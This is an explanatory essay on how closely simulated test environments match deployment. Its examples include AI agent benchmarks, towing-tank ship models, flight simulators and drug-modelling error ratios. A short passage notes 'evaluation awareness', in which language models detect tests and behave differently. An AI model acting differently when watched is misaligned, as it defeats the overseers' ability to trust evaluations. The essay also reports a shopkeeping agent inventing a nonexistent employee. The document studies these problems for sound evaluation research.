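# How closely simulated test environments match real-world deployment: definitions, measures and limits

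## What a test environment stands in for, and where the two can differ

People who make ships, drugs, cars, robots and AI systems test them in stand-ins for the real world before releasing them. Naval architects tow scale models of hulls through tanks of water. Drug developers dose animals before people, and emissions laboratories run cars on rollers instead of roads. AI companies give a language model a made-up inbox or employer and observe what it does. An *evaluation environment* is a simulated or sealed-off setting for testing. The *system under test* is the thing being tested, such as a hull or a chatbot. The *referent* is the real setting that the environment replaces, or trusted data about that setting.

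A tester who tows a model hull through a tank wants to learn about a ship at sea, and can do so only by assuming that the evaluation environment matches its referent in the respects that matter. The degree of that match is usually called *fidelity*. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption explicitly for simulated audits of AI models, in which an auditing model invents a situation and plays the surroundings while the audited model acts in it. The paper says the validity of such an audit depends on the audited model behaving as it would in real use.

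In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) want testers to state the environment, scenarios, measuring procedure, uncertainty and assumptions behind every result, and to say only that the result "supports, but does not by itself prove" a claim about deployment. They worry more about unstated assumptions than about any one false assumption, because when something is left unstated, readers tend to assume whatever is most favourable.

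### A mock shop

Suppose a shop wants an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate software as well as write, to handle customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a mock shop for testing such agents, with 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a policy document and fifteen software tools, seven of which can change the shop's records. A separate language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. In one script, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

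When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the figures Mei Davis asked for. There are 115 such retail tasks, and in 2024 an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of them. Whether a manager can read that percentage as the share of real customers the agent could serve depends on how closely the mock shop matches the real one.

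### Why testers simulate

One reason for the manager to test the agent in a mock shop rather than on real customers is cost. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had to recruit 451 people to replace τ-bench's simulated customers on 165 tasks (the retail tasks plus 50 set at an airline). Simulated customers need no recruiting and are available at any hour. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists several benefits of simulation, including low cost, scale, fast iteration and the ability to change one component while holding the rest fixed.

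The speed of a test depends on the grading as much as on the conversation. Judging a real service call can require both the customer, who knows whether the problem was solved, and an expert who knows the shop's rules. Yao and colleagues avoided this by writing each script so that only one final database state could be correct. Writing the scripts was slow, careful work, but a program can then grade every run immediately.

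A simulation also lets the tester repeat an event under identical conditions, which would hardly be possible at a real returns desk. Mei Davis can return the same bottle eight times, each time to a shop in the same condition. Yao and colleagues used this repetition to measure consistency. The GPT-4o agent succeeded on about 61% of single attempts but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task.

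Simulation also makes testing safer. If an agent wrongly refunds a thousand orders in the mock shop, nobody loses any money. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that a perfectly realistic safety test, run without precautions, might cause the harm that testers hoped to catch early. The paper considers current tests far from that point and argues that test environments could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous, for instance if testers set goals whose pursuit is unlikely to hurt anyone.

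A test can also be partly simulated. Singh and colleagues describe a series of stages: a fixed set of test questions, pure simulation, real software in simulated surroundings, real hardware in simulated surroundings, a supervised field trial, and monitoring after release. Each stage removes a simplifying assumption and introduces a new risk. The shop might connect the agent to its real order system while keeping the fake customers, and later admit a few real customers with a clerk approving each refund. Singh and colleagues warn against reading the series as a ranking of quality. A field trial with a handful of friendly customers provides little evidence about fraudsters, whom a simulation could have included.

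### Accuracy, repeatability, resolution, validation

Engineers who test military systems have argued about the word "fidelity" for decades, and their terms also work well for simulated test environments. *Constructing a Metric for Fidelity in Model Validation* (Weeks, Jones and Key, 2022), a guide from a US Air Force test centre, defines fidelity as the level of consistency between a model and a referent. It splits fidelity into accuracy, repeatability and resolution, then combines them into a single score between zero and one.

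*Accuracy* is closeness to the true value. If the agent on the real desk resolves, say, 80% of requests in an average week, the mock shop is accurate if its average is also near 80%. *Repeatability* is how similar the results are when the same conditions recur. If real weeks swing between 70% and 90% while the mock shop returns 80% every time, the mock shop has the right average but too little spread. Its steadiness doesn't make it a better simulation, because for Weeks and colleagues a faithful model of an erratic thing is itself erratic. *Resolution* is how finely a value can be determined. With 115 tasks that an agent either passes or fails, a single run cannot show a difference smaller than one task, which is a little under one percentage point.

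Repeatable results in a simulation are easy to mistake for evidence about the real world, but as Singh and colleagues put it, "Reproducibility is not transfer". A tester who fixes the software versions and the random numbers can get the same score on every run, even if that score is a poor measure of real-world performance.

*Verifying* a simulation means checking it against its designer's specification, and *validating* it means checking it against the real world. If the designer specified that refunds in the mock shop take effect immediately, verification confirms that they do. Validation would show that real refunds take three days.

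The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The statement of that use must be detailed and cover the class of problem, how people will apply the simulation, and the kind of output they will take from it. A separate step, *accreditation*, is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

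By this definition, a simulation can be valid only for a particular use. The mock shop could be good enough for choosing between two agents but useless for forecasting how many wrong refunds one of them will issue in December. Singh and colleagues take the same position on AI testing, writing that fidelity is always fidelity to a claim. For example, a robot simulator with photorealistic images but inaccurate contact forces is fine for testing the robot's vision, but not for testing its grip. Practice lags behind the definition, though. Weeks and colleagues report that thorough validation is rare, and that it often ends in a yes-or-no verdict that nobody rechecks during the model's lifetime.

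### Six sources of mismatch

An agent that does well in the mock shop may face different conditions when the manager moves it to the real desk. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible differences into four categories from robotics and control theory: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how its surroundings respond, and what counts as reward. A slightly different division is more useful for a shop, because other people, the measuring instrument and the passage of time each cause separate problems.

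The most obvious difference is in the inputs. τ-bench's simulated customers write fluent English, while real customers make typos, wander off the subject or write in another language. Liu and colleagues describe how an agent can understand a request in another language and still fail. For example, a customer asks in Chinese for the blue bottle. The agent chooses the right tool but copies the Chinese word for "blue" into the colour field, and the order system rejects the request because it accepts only English values.

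The state of the shop and its tools can differ as well. Every tool in τ-bench is a short program that gives the same answer to the same request from the same starting state. A live refund system sometimes times out or returns an incomplete response, and the agent then has to work out whether the refund went through. Mismatches can also make a competent agent look incompetent. In *OccuBench* (2026), a set of professional tasks in which a language model simulates the software around the agent, one simulator left a database specialist off a staff list, although the specification included that person. The agent assigned the job to the only person listed, a manager, and failed for not choosing a specialist. In two other cases, a simulator invented rooms or enforced rules that nobody had written. These are failures of verification, because the simulator broke its own specification.

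People are harder to imitate than software. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers cooperate too readily, volunteer all their details at the start, and quietly change course when the agent makes a mistake, where a person would push back. The testing firm Andon Labs had tested models on a simulated vending business where software played the customers. Then, for about a month in 2025, it and the AI company Anthropic let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that staff talked the agent into numerous discount codes and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that human customers were the biggest reason for the worse performance. But Anthropic's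 employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, so the office store is itself a doubtful stand-in for an ordinary shop.

Actions in a mock shop mostly have no consequences. A wrong refund changes a line in a database, and the next run restores it. In the real office store, the agent took its steepest loss after buying a lot of metal cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. After it gave out discount codes, other customers used them to negotiate lower prices for themselves. A test that resets after every conversation can't show one sale affecting another in this way. Even the office store was partly simulated, since the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

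A test and a real deployment can also differ in how they measure success, even when everything else is the same. τ-bench checks the agent's replies by substring matching, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes as looking for the required text inside them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm, in breach of the shop's policy, and still earn full marks, though the customer would presumably object. Liu and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as *G*(π) = ψ<sub>s</sub>(π) − ψ<sub>r</sub>(π), where π is the agent's way of choosing actions and the two terms are its scores in simulation and in reality. The subtraction has no clear meaning if the two scores use different metrics, such as database states in the mock shop and complaints in the real one.

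Finally, the two can differ in how long they run. A conversation in the mock shop lasts a few dozen messages at most, while a deployed agent may work for weeks, carrying forward its notes and mistakes. Anthropic's shopkeeper announced a plan to abolish discount codes and was offering them again within days. At the end of March it described a restocking conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this. The real shop also changes over time, so a mock shop that matched it in spring may be wrong by Christmas, when the returns policy and half the stock have changed.

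### Four views of fidelity

A language model, unlike a ship's hull in a test tank, can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Any of these mismatches might reveal the test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the evidence that leading models detect evaluations and behave differently as a result.

Which mismatches count against a test environment depends on what fidelity is, and there are four main views. The oldest and most literal is that fidelity is resemblance, so a mock shop is faithful to the degree that its customers, software and records resemble real ones in their properties and behaviour. Others take fidelity to be correct prediction, so the results agents get in the mock shop must match those they later get in the real one, even if the mock shop looks nothing like a shop. For many who audit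 AI models, fidelity is indistinguishability, which means the agent must be unable to tell the mock shop from a real one. Sceptics hold that nobody can show that a simulation has enough fidelity to support a decision about deployment, however good the simulation is.

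## The view that fidelity is resemblance to the real system

The best argument for treating fidelity as resemblance is that an agent's score in the mock shop depends on the agent and on whatever it meets there, such as the wording of requests, the software's responses and the shop's rules. If all of these are the same as in the real shop and behave the same way, only chance could make the score differ.

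The argument also applies to unobserved cases. Suppose the manager fits a formula to last year's service records and uses it to forecast this year's. The formula may work until a kettle catches fire and every customer who owns that model wants a refund on the same day. Nothing in the formula corresponds to stock or a refund queue, so the manager has no reason to trust it in a recall. A mock shop with working copies of both can simulate the recall.

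In line with this reasoning, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, forbids makers of flight simulators from programming the mathematical model to be correct only at the points where inspectors test it. Such a simulator would pass every test but could not be relied on under other conditions.

### Scale models and dimensionless ratios

Naval architects have an unusually exact account of resemblance. A model hull is smaller than the ship, so they try to keep the ratios between the forces on it the same. These ratios are called dimensionless because they have no units. The forces that matter most come from the water's inertia, gravity (which pulls waves flat) and viscosity (the water's internal friction). If the hull's shape and these ratios match the ship's, the flow around the model is a scaled copy of the flow around the ship.

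Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik (2022), in *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics*, give the two ratios that have to match:

*Fn* = *V*/√(*gL*)

*Re* = *VL*/*ν*

Here *V* is the ship's speed, *L* its length, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *ν* the viscosity of the water. The Froude number, *Fn*, compares inertia with gravity and governs the waves. The Reynolds number, *Re*, compares inertia with viscosity and governs both friction and whether the flow is smooth or turbulent.

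Suppose a ship 125 metres long travels at 10 metres per second, and a 1:25 scale model of it is 5 metres long. The Froude number is proportional to speed divided by the square root of length, so the model has the same Froude number as the ship (about 0.29) at a fifth of the speed, 2 metres per second. But the Reynolds number is proportional to speed times length, so in the same fluid, a model with a fifth of the speed and a twenty-fifth of the length has 1/125 of the ship's Reynolds number. To match the Reynolds number in water, the tank's crew would have to tow the model at 250 metres per second, about as fast as an airliner, and the Froude number would then be 125 times too high.

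Building the model more carefully doesn't solve this problem. *A geosim analysis of ship resistance decomposition and scale effects* (2019) points out that a ship can be shrunk to a convenient size, but the physical properties of water stay the same. To match both the Froude and Reynolds numbers, a tank would need a liquid with 1/125 of water's viscosity. Sezen and Cakici, in *Numerical Prediction of Total Resistance Using Full Similarity Technique*, matched both numbers at four model scales, but only in software, by computing the flow of "virtual fluids".

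### Froude's remedy

In the 1870s William Froude, after whom the first ratio is named, found a way to use scale models despite the mismatch. According to Molland and Wilson, in *The Development of Hydrodynamics*, he noticed that hulls of the same shape but different sizes make similar wave patterns when their speeds are proportional to the square roots of their lengths, that is, when their Froude numbers are equal. The Science Museum Group's *One of four original Swan and Raven models* describes how he towed models of two hull designs, each built at three, six and twelve feet, behind a steam launch on the River Dart to see how the results scaled.

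Froude divided a hull's resistance into the friction of water on its skin and everything else, which is mainly the resistance from making waves. He towed the model at the ship's Froude number, measured the total resistance, and subtracted the model's calculated friction. He reasoned that at equal Froude numbers the remainder is proportional to the weight of water that the hull displaces, so at a scale of 1:25, each remaining newton on the model becomes 25³, or 15,625, newtons on the ship. He then calculated the friction on the full-sized hull and added it, because the towing test reproduced the ship's waves to scale but not its friction.

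For this he needed to know how friction varies with length. His 1872 report, *Experiments for the Determination of the Frictional Resistance of Water*, describes towing planks edgeways through water after coating them with varnish, paraffin wax, tinfoil, calico or sand. At 600 feet per minute, a varnished plank two feet long met a resistance of 0.41 pounds per square foot, and one fifty feet long only 0.25, because the front of a long plank sets the water moving and the rear then rubs against water already moving in the same direction. On a fifty-foot plank, the roughness of medium sand almost doubled the resistance compared with varnish.

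Froude's longest test plank was fifty feet, and he wanted friction figures for ships of three hundred feet. He argued that by the fiftieth foot, friction per square foot was falling so slowly that the estimate for a ship would be about the same whether the fall continued at that rate or stopped, and that the true figure had to lie between those two estimates. This is the resemblance view at its most persuasive, because Froude used his understanding of the process to set limits on a case he had never measured.

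Naval architects received Froude's method coolly until a full-scale test in which a larger vessel towed a warship, HMS Greyhound, and the measured resistance agreed substantially with the prediction from models. The method was less accurate further from the conditions he had tested. Molland and Wilson report that as ships became bigger and faster, his friction values led to significant errors in predicted power. In 1957 the International Towing Tank Conference adopted a new friction formula, and around that time testers began to apply formal correction factors for the remaining difference between models and ships.

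His division of resistance into two parts is only approximate. Terziev and colleagues explain that a hull drags a layer of water with it, and that the thickness of this layer does not shrink in proportion to the hull. The waves a model makes therefore form around a slightly different effective shape, so viscosity affects the waves as well as the friction. They cite a 1971 calculation that put the contribution of viscosity to wave resistance at up to 10%. They also report that a designer can get thousands of different predictions of a ship's power needs, depending on the method chosen for each component. Computing the flow at full size would avoid scaling. In 2022 they thought the field was not ready to give up model tests, because it lacked computing power and published measurements from real ships to check the computations against.

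A towing-tank test can be useful even when one of its two governing ratios is wrong by a factor of 125, provided that the testers know what the mismatch does and can correct for it. Looking at the model is a poor way to find out which mismatches matter. The lecture *Some Effects of Scale in Ship Model Testing* notes that the most visible difference between a ship and its model is the much greater extent of white water around the ship, whereas the most important scale effects come from the Reynolds number.

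### A score for resemblance

Testers of a new weapon may have only a simulation and a handful of real trials. Weeks and colleagues designed their fidelity score for this situation at the US Air Force's Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques Center of Excellence, or STAT COE. They give the simulation and the real system the same inputs, then compare the average and the spread of the outputs. The accuracy part of the score is

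*f*<sub>a</sub> = exp(−½((*x̄*<sub>m</sub> − *x̄*<sub>r</sub>)/*s*<sub>r</sub>)²)

where *x̄*<sub>m</sub> and *x̄*<sub>r</sub> are the averages of the model (the simulation) and the referent, and *s*<sub>r</sub> is the referent's spread. Identical averages score 1. Averages that are one spread apart score 0.61, and three spreads apart 0.01. The second part compares the spreads themselves:

*f*<sub>v</sub> = exp(−(*s*<sub>m</sub> − *s*<sub>r</sub>)²/(*s*<sub>m</sub>*s*<sub>r</sub>))

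Each spread combines run-to-run variation, with standard deviation *σ*, and limited resolution, which means the true value could lie anywhere in an interval of width *δ*. The spread is √(*σ*² + *δ*²/12). Overall fidelity is *f*<sub>a</sub> × *f*<sub>v</sub>, so a good match in one part cannot make up for a bad match in the other.

Weeks and colleagues try the score on an imaginary missile whose flight time, in minutes, depends on distance and launch angle. The testers fire the missile five times at each of four settings and run the simulation a hundred times at each. The true values, which real testers would not know, are these:

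| Setting | Real mean and spread | Simulated mean and spread | Accuracy | Variability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 20, 2.1 | 20, 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean wrong | 25, 2.1 | 30, 2.08 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Spread wrong | 20, 3.3 | 20, 8.02 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Both wrong | 25, 3.3 | 30, 8.02 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

In the second row, the simulation is off by five minutes, which is 2.38 times the real spread of 2.1, so its accuracy score is exp(−2.38²/2), or about 0.06. In the last row, the simulation is also off by five minutes, but its accuracy score is 0.32 because the real flights vary more, with a spread of 3.3. Even more oddly, the simulation's final score is higher where both its average and its spread are wrong (0.14) than where only its average is wrong (0.06).

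Weeks and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is less strict about accuracy when the referent is noisy. This is partly reasonable, since a thirty-minute flight looks less out of place among flights that vary a lot. But someone who has to clear an area before the missile lands cares about the five-minute difference even if flights vary a lot, and the formula has no term for what the user needs. Weeks and colleagues deliberately left out weights set by users, which would have made the score subjective. They treat intended use as a separate part of a wider framework, whose current version STAT COE calls Model Validation Levels.

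Scarce data cause further problems. In one simulated set of trials, the setting where missile and simulation truly agree scored 0.90, and the two worst settings scored almost the same, at 0.11 and 0.12. Military testers often have only one real trial at a given setting, so they can't calculate the standard deviation the formula needs.

### How flight simulators qualify

Airlines train and check pilots in flight simulators. During a check, the pilot is the system under test and the aircraft is the referent. To qualify a simulator in the United States, an operator runs it through a long list of manoeuvres and compares the results with reference data, much of it recorded in flight tests. In a normal take-off, for example, the FAA requires the simulator's airspeed to be within 3 knots of the aircraft's, pitch within 1.5 degrees and height within 6 metres, from brake release until the aircraft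 is at least 61 metres up. In a normal climb, the rate of climb must be within 100 feet per minute or 5%, whichever is more lenient. The FAA allows these tolerances because mathematical models and reference data are often inexact.

Each quantity has to pass separately, and nobody combines the results into a single score. Many of the limits are also in plain units, so an error of 4 knots on take-off is too large however much the reference data vary. This avoids the oddity in the missile example.

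But a list of tests covers only what its authors thought of. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) acknowledges that the agency's earlier stall tests mostly checked the speed at which a stall begins and did little to check how the aircraft handles afterwards. In 2009 Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled at an angle of about 14 degrees, and the angle reached about 27 degrees over the next half-minute as the pilot responded wrongly. The FAA concluded that poor simulators may have contributed to several accidents, including this one.

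The agency now requires a simulator used for full-stall training to model the aircraft to at least ten degrees beyond the stalling angle. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, had objected to a fixed figure because a pilot who recovers correctly reduces the angle at once. US accident investigators supported the requirement because the angle had typically peaked about ten degrees past the stall in the accidents and incidents they had examined. Both were describing real flights, but they disagreed about whether the simulator had to resemble a flight in which the pilot recovers correctly or one in which the pilot does not.

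Few pilots stall airliners on purpose, so flight data on stalls are scarce. For some older simulators, the FAA dropped certain numerical stall tests because the data might not exist, and instead relies on expert pilots to judge whether the simulated stall is right. *CS-FSTD Issue 1* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, divides a simulator's aerodynamic model into a region checked by flight tests, a region based on wind tunnels or analysis, and a region of extrapolation. It confines training to the first two, where confidence is high or moderate. These regulators rely on resemblance more than almost anyone, yet they trust it only to a limited extent beyond the conditions people have observed.

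### Which features have to match?

Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so a tester cannot measure resemblance by counting matching features. The mock shop could copy the real one in a thousand details and still lack the one that determines whether the agent issues wrong refunds. Similarly, a towing tank is a well-established way to estimate the power a ship needs, but it may be unsuited to a different question, such as how to adjust the ship's trim (the tilt of the hull from bow to stern) to save fuel. Le Strat and Terziev (2025), in *Scale effects on ship vertical force and trim moment*, warn that optimizing trim on a scale model may be questionable because researchers have rarely studied how scale affects it.

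Defenders of the resemblance view can borrow the condition that the US Department of Defense attaches to validation by stating the use first and then requiring resemblance only where that use needs it. European aviation law is moving in this direction. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), most of which applies from April 2028, a simulator's certificate will grade fourteen features separately, including the layout of the flight deck, the feel of the controls, handling on the ground, motion, the view from the windows, and weather. The grades are specific, representative, generic and none. For aeroplanes, the top class of full flight simulator corresponds to "specific" on all fourteen. One class of simpler trainer has a specific flight deck and specific aircraft systems but no motion and no view outside, so it would work well for learning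 a checklist but poorly for learning to land.

Training organizations will be able to choose a device based on the training task. EASA's *Update of the flight simulation training device requirements* (2025) sets out a method in which the organization analyses what a pilot has to learn, decides the lowest acceptable grade for each feature, and picks any device that meets or exceeds them all. EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)* describes the method as optional. The FAA applied similar reasoning to stalls. It first proposed that all new simulators should qualify for full-stall training, but required this only of those that airlines would use for that training.

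Stall training also shows that a simulator may become inadequate when its use changes, even if it resembles the aircraft as closely as before. After the crash of flight 3407, Congress made stall training compulsory for airline pilots, and the FAA found that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft well enough for it.

Stating the use is a good reply, but it assumes that someone can work out from the use which features matter. Froude could do so because he had a theory of what slows a ship, and aviation regulators have flight tests and accident investigations to guide them. The shop manager can state a precise use, such as forecasting how many wrong refunds the agent will issue in December, but has no comparable theory for judging whether customers' typos matter more to that forecast than timeouts in the refund system. One way around this is to copy as much as possible, for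 instance by running the agent in the same software it will use after release, though nobody can copy the customers so directly. The manager could also set resemblance aside and compare outcomes, dividing the number of wrong refunds in the mock shop by the number in the real one.

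## The view that fidelity is correct prediction, measured by ratios

A manager who compares outcomes in this way no longer has to ask whether the mock shop looks real. Suppose tests in the mock shop predict 12 wrong refunds in every 100,000 conversations. If the agent then makes about 12 on the real desk, the mock shop was faithful for that purpose, however crude its customers were. If the agent makes 30, the prediction was poor, and having lifelike customers doesn't change that.

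People who hold this view argue that testers want a forecast of what will happen in deployment. A mismatch between the simulation and deployment therefore matters only if it makes the forecast wrong, so testers don't need a theory of which features count. Forecasts also help settle disputes, because engineers who disagree about whether a simulated customer is realistic enough can compare the predicted number of refunds with the actual number.

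Air-pollution modelling provides an example. On six nights, researchers released a tracer gas near a large building in downtown Salt Lake City and measured how much of it reached monitors up to six kilometres away. *Use of Urban 2000 Field Data to Determine Whether There Are Significant Differences* (Hanna, Fabian and colleagues, 2004) compared the measurements with the predictions of six models. One was HPAC, a large program that the US Department of Defense uses to track clouds of hazardous gas. Another was a one-line formula in which the concentration falls with the square of the distance from the source. The formula bears no resemblance to the city, but its errors were about as large as HPAC's, and the scatter of the two models' errors did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

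### Ratios and how to average them

The basic measure is the predicted rate divided by the observed rate, *P*/*O*. For 12 predicted and 30 observed, it is 0.4. To put overestimates and underestimates on the same footing, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper on forecasting how often a chatbot will misbehave, use the *symmetric multiplicative error*:

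*E* = max(*P*/*O*, *O*/*P*)

A perfect forecast has an *E* of 1×. In the example, *E* is 30/12, or 2.5×, and it would also be 2.5× if the manager had predicted 30 and observed 12.

Subtraction works badly for rare events. If the forecast was 12 wrong refunds in 100,000 and the actual number was 30, wrong refunds were two and a half times as common as forecast, but the difference is only 0.018 percentage points. The same difference between 10,012 and 10,030 in 100,000 would be negligible. Percentage errors are little better, because they are larger for forecasts that are too high than for forecasts that are too low by the same factor. A forecast that is 2.5 times too low is off by 60%, and one that is 2.5 times too high is off by 150%. Always forecasting zero never gives an error above 100%.

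Averaging ratios can mislead a tester. Suppose one forecast is half the observed rate and another is double it, so the ratios of predicted to observed are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests that the forecasts run 25% too high. But if the tester divides observed by predicted instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the average is still 1.25, which now suggests that the forecasts run too low.

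Logarithms remove this contradiction, because halving and doubling are equal steps in opposite directions on a log scale. Drug modellers, who call *P*/*O* the *fold error*, use two log averages:

log AFE = average of log(*P*/*O*)

log AAFE = average of |log(*P*/*O*)|

*Tissue Distribution and Pharmacokinetic Characteristics of Aztreonam Based on Multi-Species PBPK Model* explains that the average fold error (AFE) measures the direction of the bias, and the absolute average fold error (AAFE) measures the typical size of the errors. If two forecasts have ratios of 0.5 and 2, the AFE is 1, which indicates no overall bias, because the two errors cancel. The AAFE is 2, because each forecast is wrong by a factor of two. A tester who reported only the AFE would make this poor simulation look perfect.

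A log average also reduces the influence of a single huge miss. If three forecasts are off by 1.2× and a fourth by 21×, the ordinary average of the errors is 6.2× and the log average is 2.5×. The log average describes the group better, but it barely shows that one forecast failed completely, so the worst error should be reported separately.

### Zeros and small counts

Nobody can divide by zero, and tests for rare harms often find none. Williams and colleagues deal with this by *Jeffreys smoothing*. When a tester has seen *K* events in *N* conversations, the estimated rate is not *K*/*N* but

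(*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1)

which amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to the data. Suppose the agent makes no wrong refunds in 100,000 mock conversations and four in 100,000 real ones. The smoothed rates are 0.5 and 4.5 per 100,000, and the error is 9×.

That 9× depends partly on the choice of smoothing. An older method, Laplace smoothing, adds a whole event and a whole non-event, which would make the error 5×. The size of the test matters even more. If the manager had run only 10,000 mock conversations and again seen no wrong refunds, the smoothed forecast would be about 5 per 100,000, and the error would shrink to 1.1×. A tenth of the testing would have produced a much better-looking result. A ratio that involves a zero therefore means little without the underlying counts.

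Ratios of small counts are unreliable even when neither count is zero. Suppose the agent makes two wrong refunds in the mock shop and six in an equally large number of real conversations. The smoothed ratio is 6.5/2.5, an error of 2.6×. But if the true rates were identical, each of the eight refunds would be equally likely to fall in either sample, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time. Counts of 200 and 600 give a similar error, 3.0×, but chance is then not a plausible explanation.

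When forecasts are scored by ratios, a false forecast can even score better than a true one. If a harm is so rare that a tester expects only 0.1 events in the planned sample, the tester will probably see none, and smoothing will turn that zero into half an event. The forecast with the best expected ratio is therefore half an event, which is five times the true rate.

For formal tests, statisticians prefer a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true rate. Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood:

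−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *K* and *N* are the real counts, and a lower score is better. The score measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is right. Unlike the ratio, it also accounts for the amount of evidence. With 30 wrong refunds in 100,000 real conversations, a forecast of 12 per 100,000 scores 282.8 and a forecast of 30 scores 273.3. The difference of 9.5 means the real count is about 13,000 times as probable under the second forecast. With 3 wrong refunds in 10,000 conversations, the first forecast is still off by a factor of 2.5, but the real count is only 2.6 times as probable under the second.

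When testers average the score over many kinds of harm, common harms dominate the average, even if they are trivial, because the score penalizes a 2.5× underestimate ten times as heavily for a harm seen 300 times as for one seen 30 times. Williams and colleagues cared most about large multiplicative misses, so they described their results with the ratio and used the score only to test whether their forecasts beat simpler ones.

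### The twofold rule in drug modelling

Drug developers have used ratio rules for years. A *physiologically based pharmacokinetic* (PBPK) model computes a drug's concentration in the blood and tissues over time from how fast the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes it. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the reporting of physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) modelling and simulation* (2018), companies mainly use these models to predict interactions between drugs and to choose starting doses for children and the first human volunteers. The predictions can replace experiments on people. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Simulations in Lieu of Clinical Pharmacology Studies* describes models that supported the application for approval of asciminib, a leukaemia drug.

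The usual standard is that a prediction succeeds if it is within a factor of two of the observed value:

0.5 ≤ *P*/*O* ≤ 2

The asciminib paper writes the same rule as a log ratio between −0.301 and 0.301, since 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. It also counts an AAFE of 2 or less as a success and applies a second, stricter limit of 25%. *Forecasting Fetal Buprenorphine Exposure through Maternal–Fetal Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling* required ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. *Predicting Food–Drug Interactions between Piperine and CYP3A4 Substrate Drugs Using PBPK Modeling* notes that some researchers allow a factor of three, though two is the most common.

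The factor-of-two threshold comes more from custom than from any calculation of what patients can tolerate. *Towards best use and regulatory acceptance of generic physiologically based kinetic (PBK) models* quotes the World Health Organization as saying that predictions within a factor of two, on average, have "frequently been considered adequate".

The twofold rule works worst for drug interactions. Modellers express an interaction as the patient's total exposure to a drug with a second drug present, divided by the exposure without it. A ratio of 1 means no interaction, and a ratio of 3 means the second drug triples the exposure. *Pharmacokinetics of the CYP3A4 and CYP2B6 Inducer Carbamazepine* points out that if there is no interaction, the rule accepts any prediction from 0.5 to 2, or from half the exposure to double. A program that always predicted no interaction would pass whenever the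 true ratio was between 0.5 and 2.

*Critique of the Two-fold Measure of Prediction Success for Ratios* proposed limits that tighten as the interaction gets weaker. Modellers now call them the Guest limits, after the paper's first author. For an observed ratio *R* of at least 1, the permitted factor is

(*δ* + 2(*R* − 1))/*R*

where *δ* allows for variation between studies. (If *R* is below 1, the modeller uses 1/*R*.) *Physiologically based pharmacokinetic modelling to predict the clinical effect of CYP3A inhibitors/inducers* sets *δ* at 1.25, which gives these ranges:

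| Observed ratio | Twofold rule accepts | Guest limits accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1.23 to 3.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 to 10 | 2.7 to 9.25 |
| 10 | 5 to 20 | 5.2 to 19.25 |

The program that always outputs "no interaction" now passes only for true ratios up to 1.5. This is an improvement, but the program still passes when it misses a 50% rise in exposure.

In the critique's test on interactions with midazolam, a sedative, the new rule reduced the measured accuracy by 21%. It also removed a pattern that earlier studies had reported, in which models seemed to predict strong interactions less well than weak ones. The twofold rule had created this pattern by being too lenient on weak interactions. The choice of rule matters less when a model is accurate. In *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite*, 27 of 30 predicted exposure ratios passed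 the twofold rule, and 25 also passed the Guest limits. Some modellers still use the twofold rule. *Physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling supports investigation of potential drug-drug interactions* used it and listed its bias towards success among the limitations.

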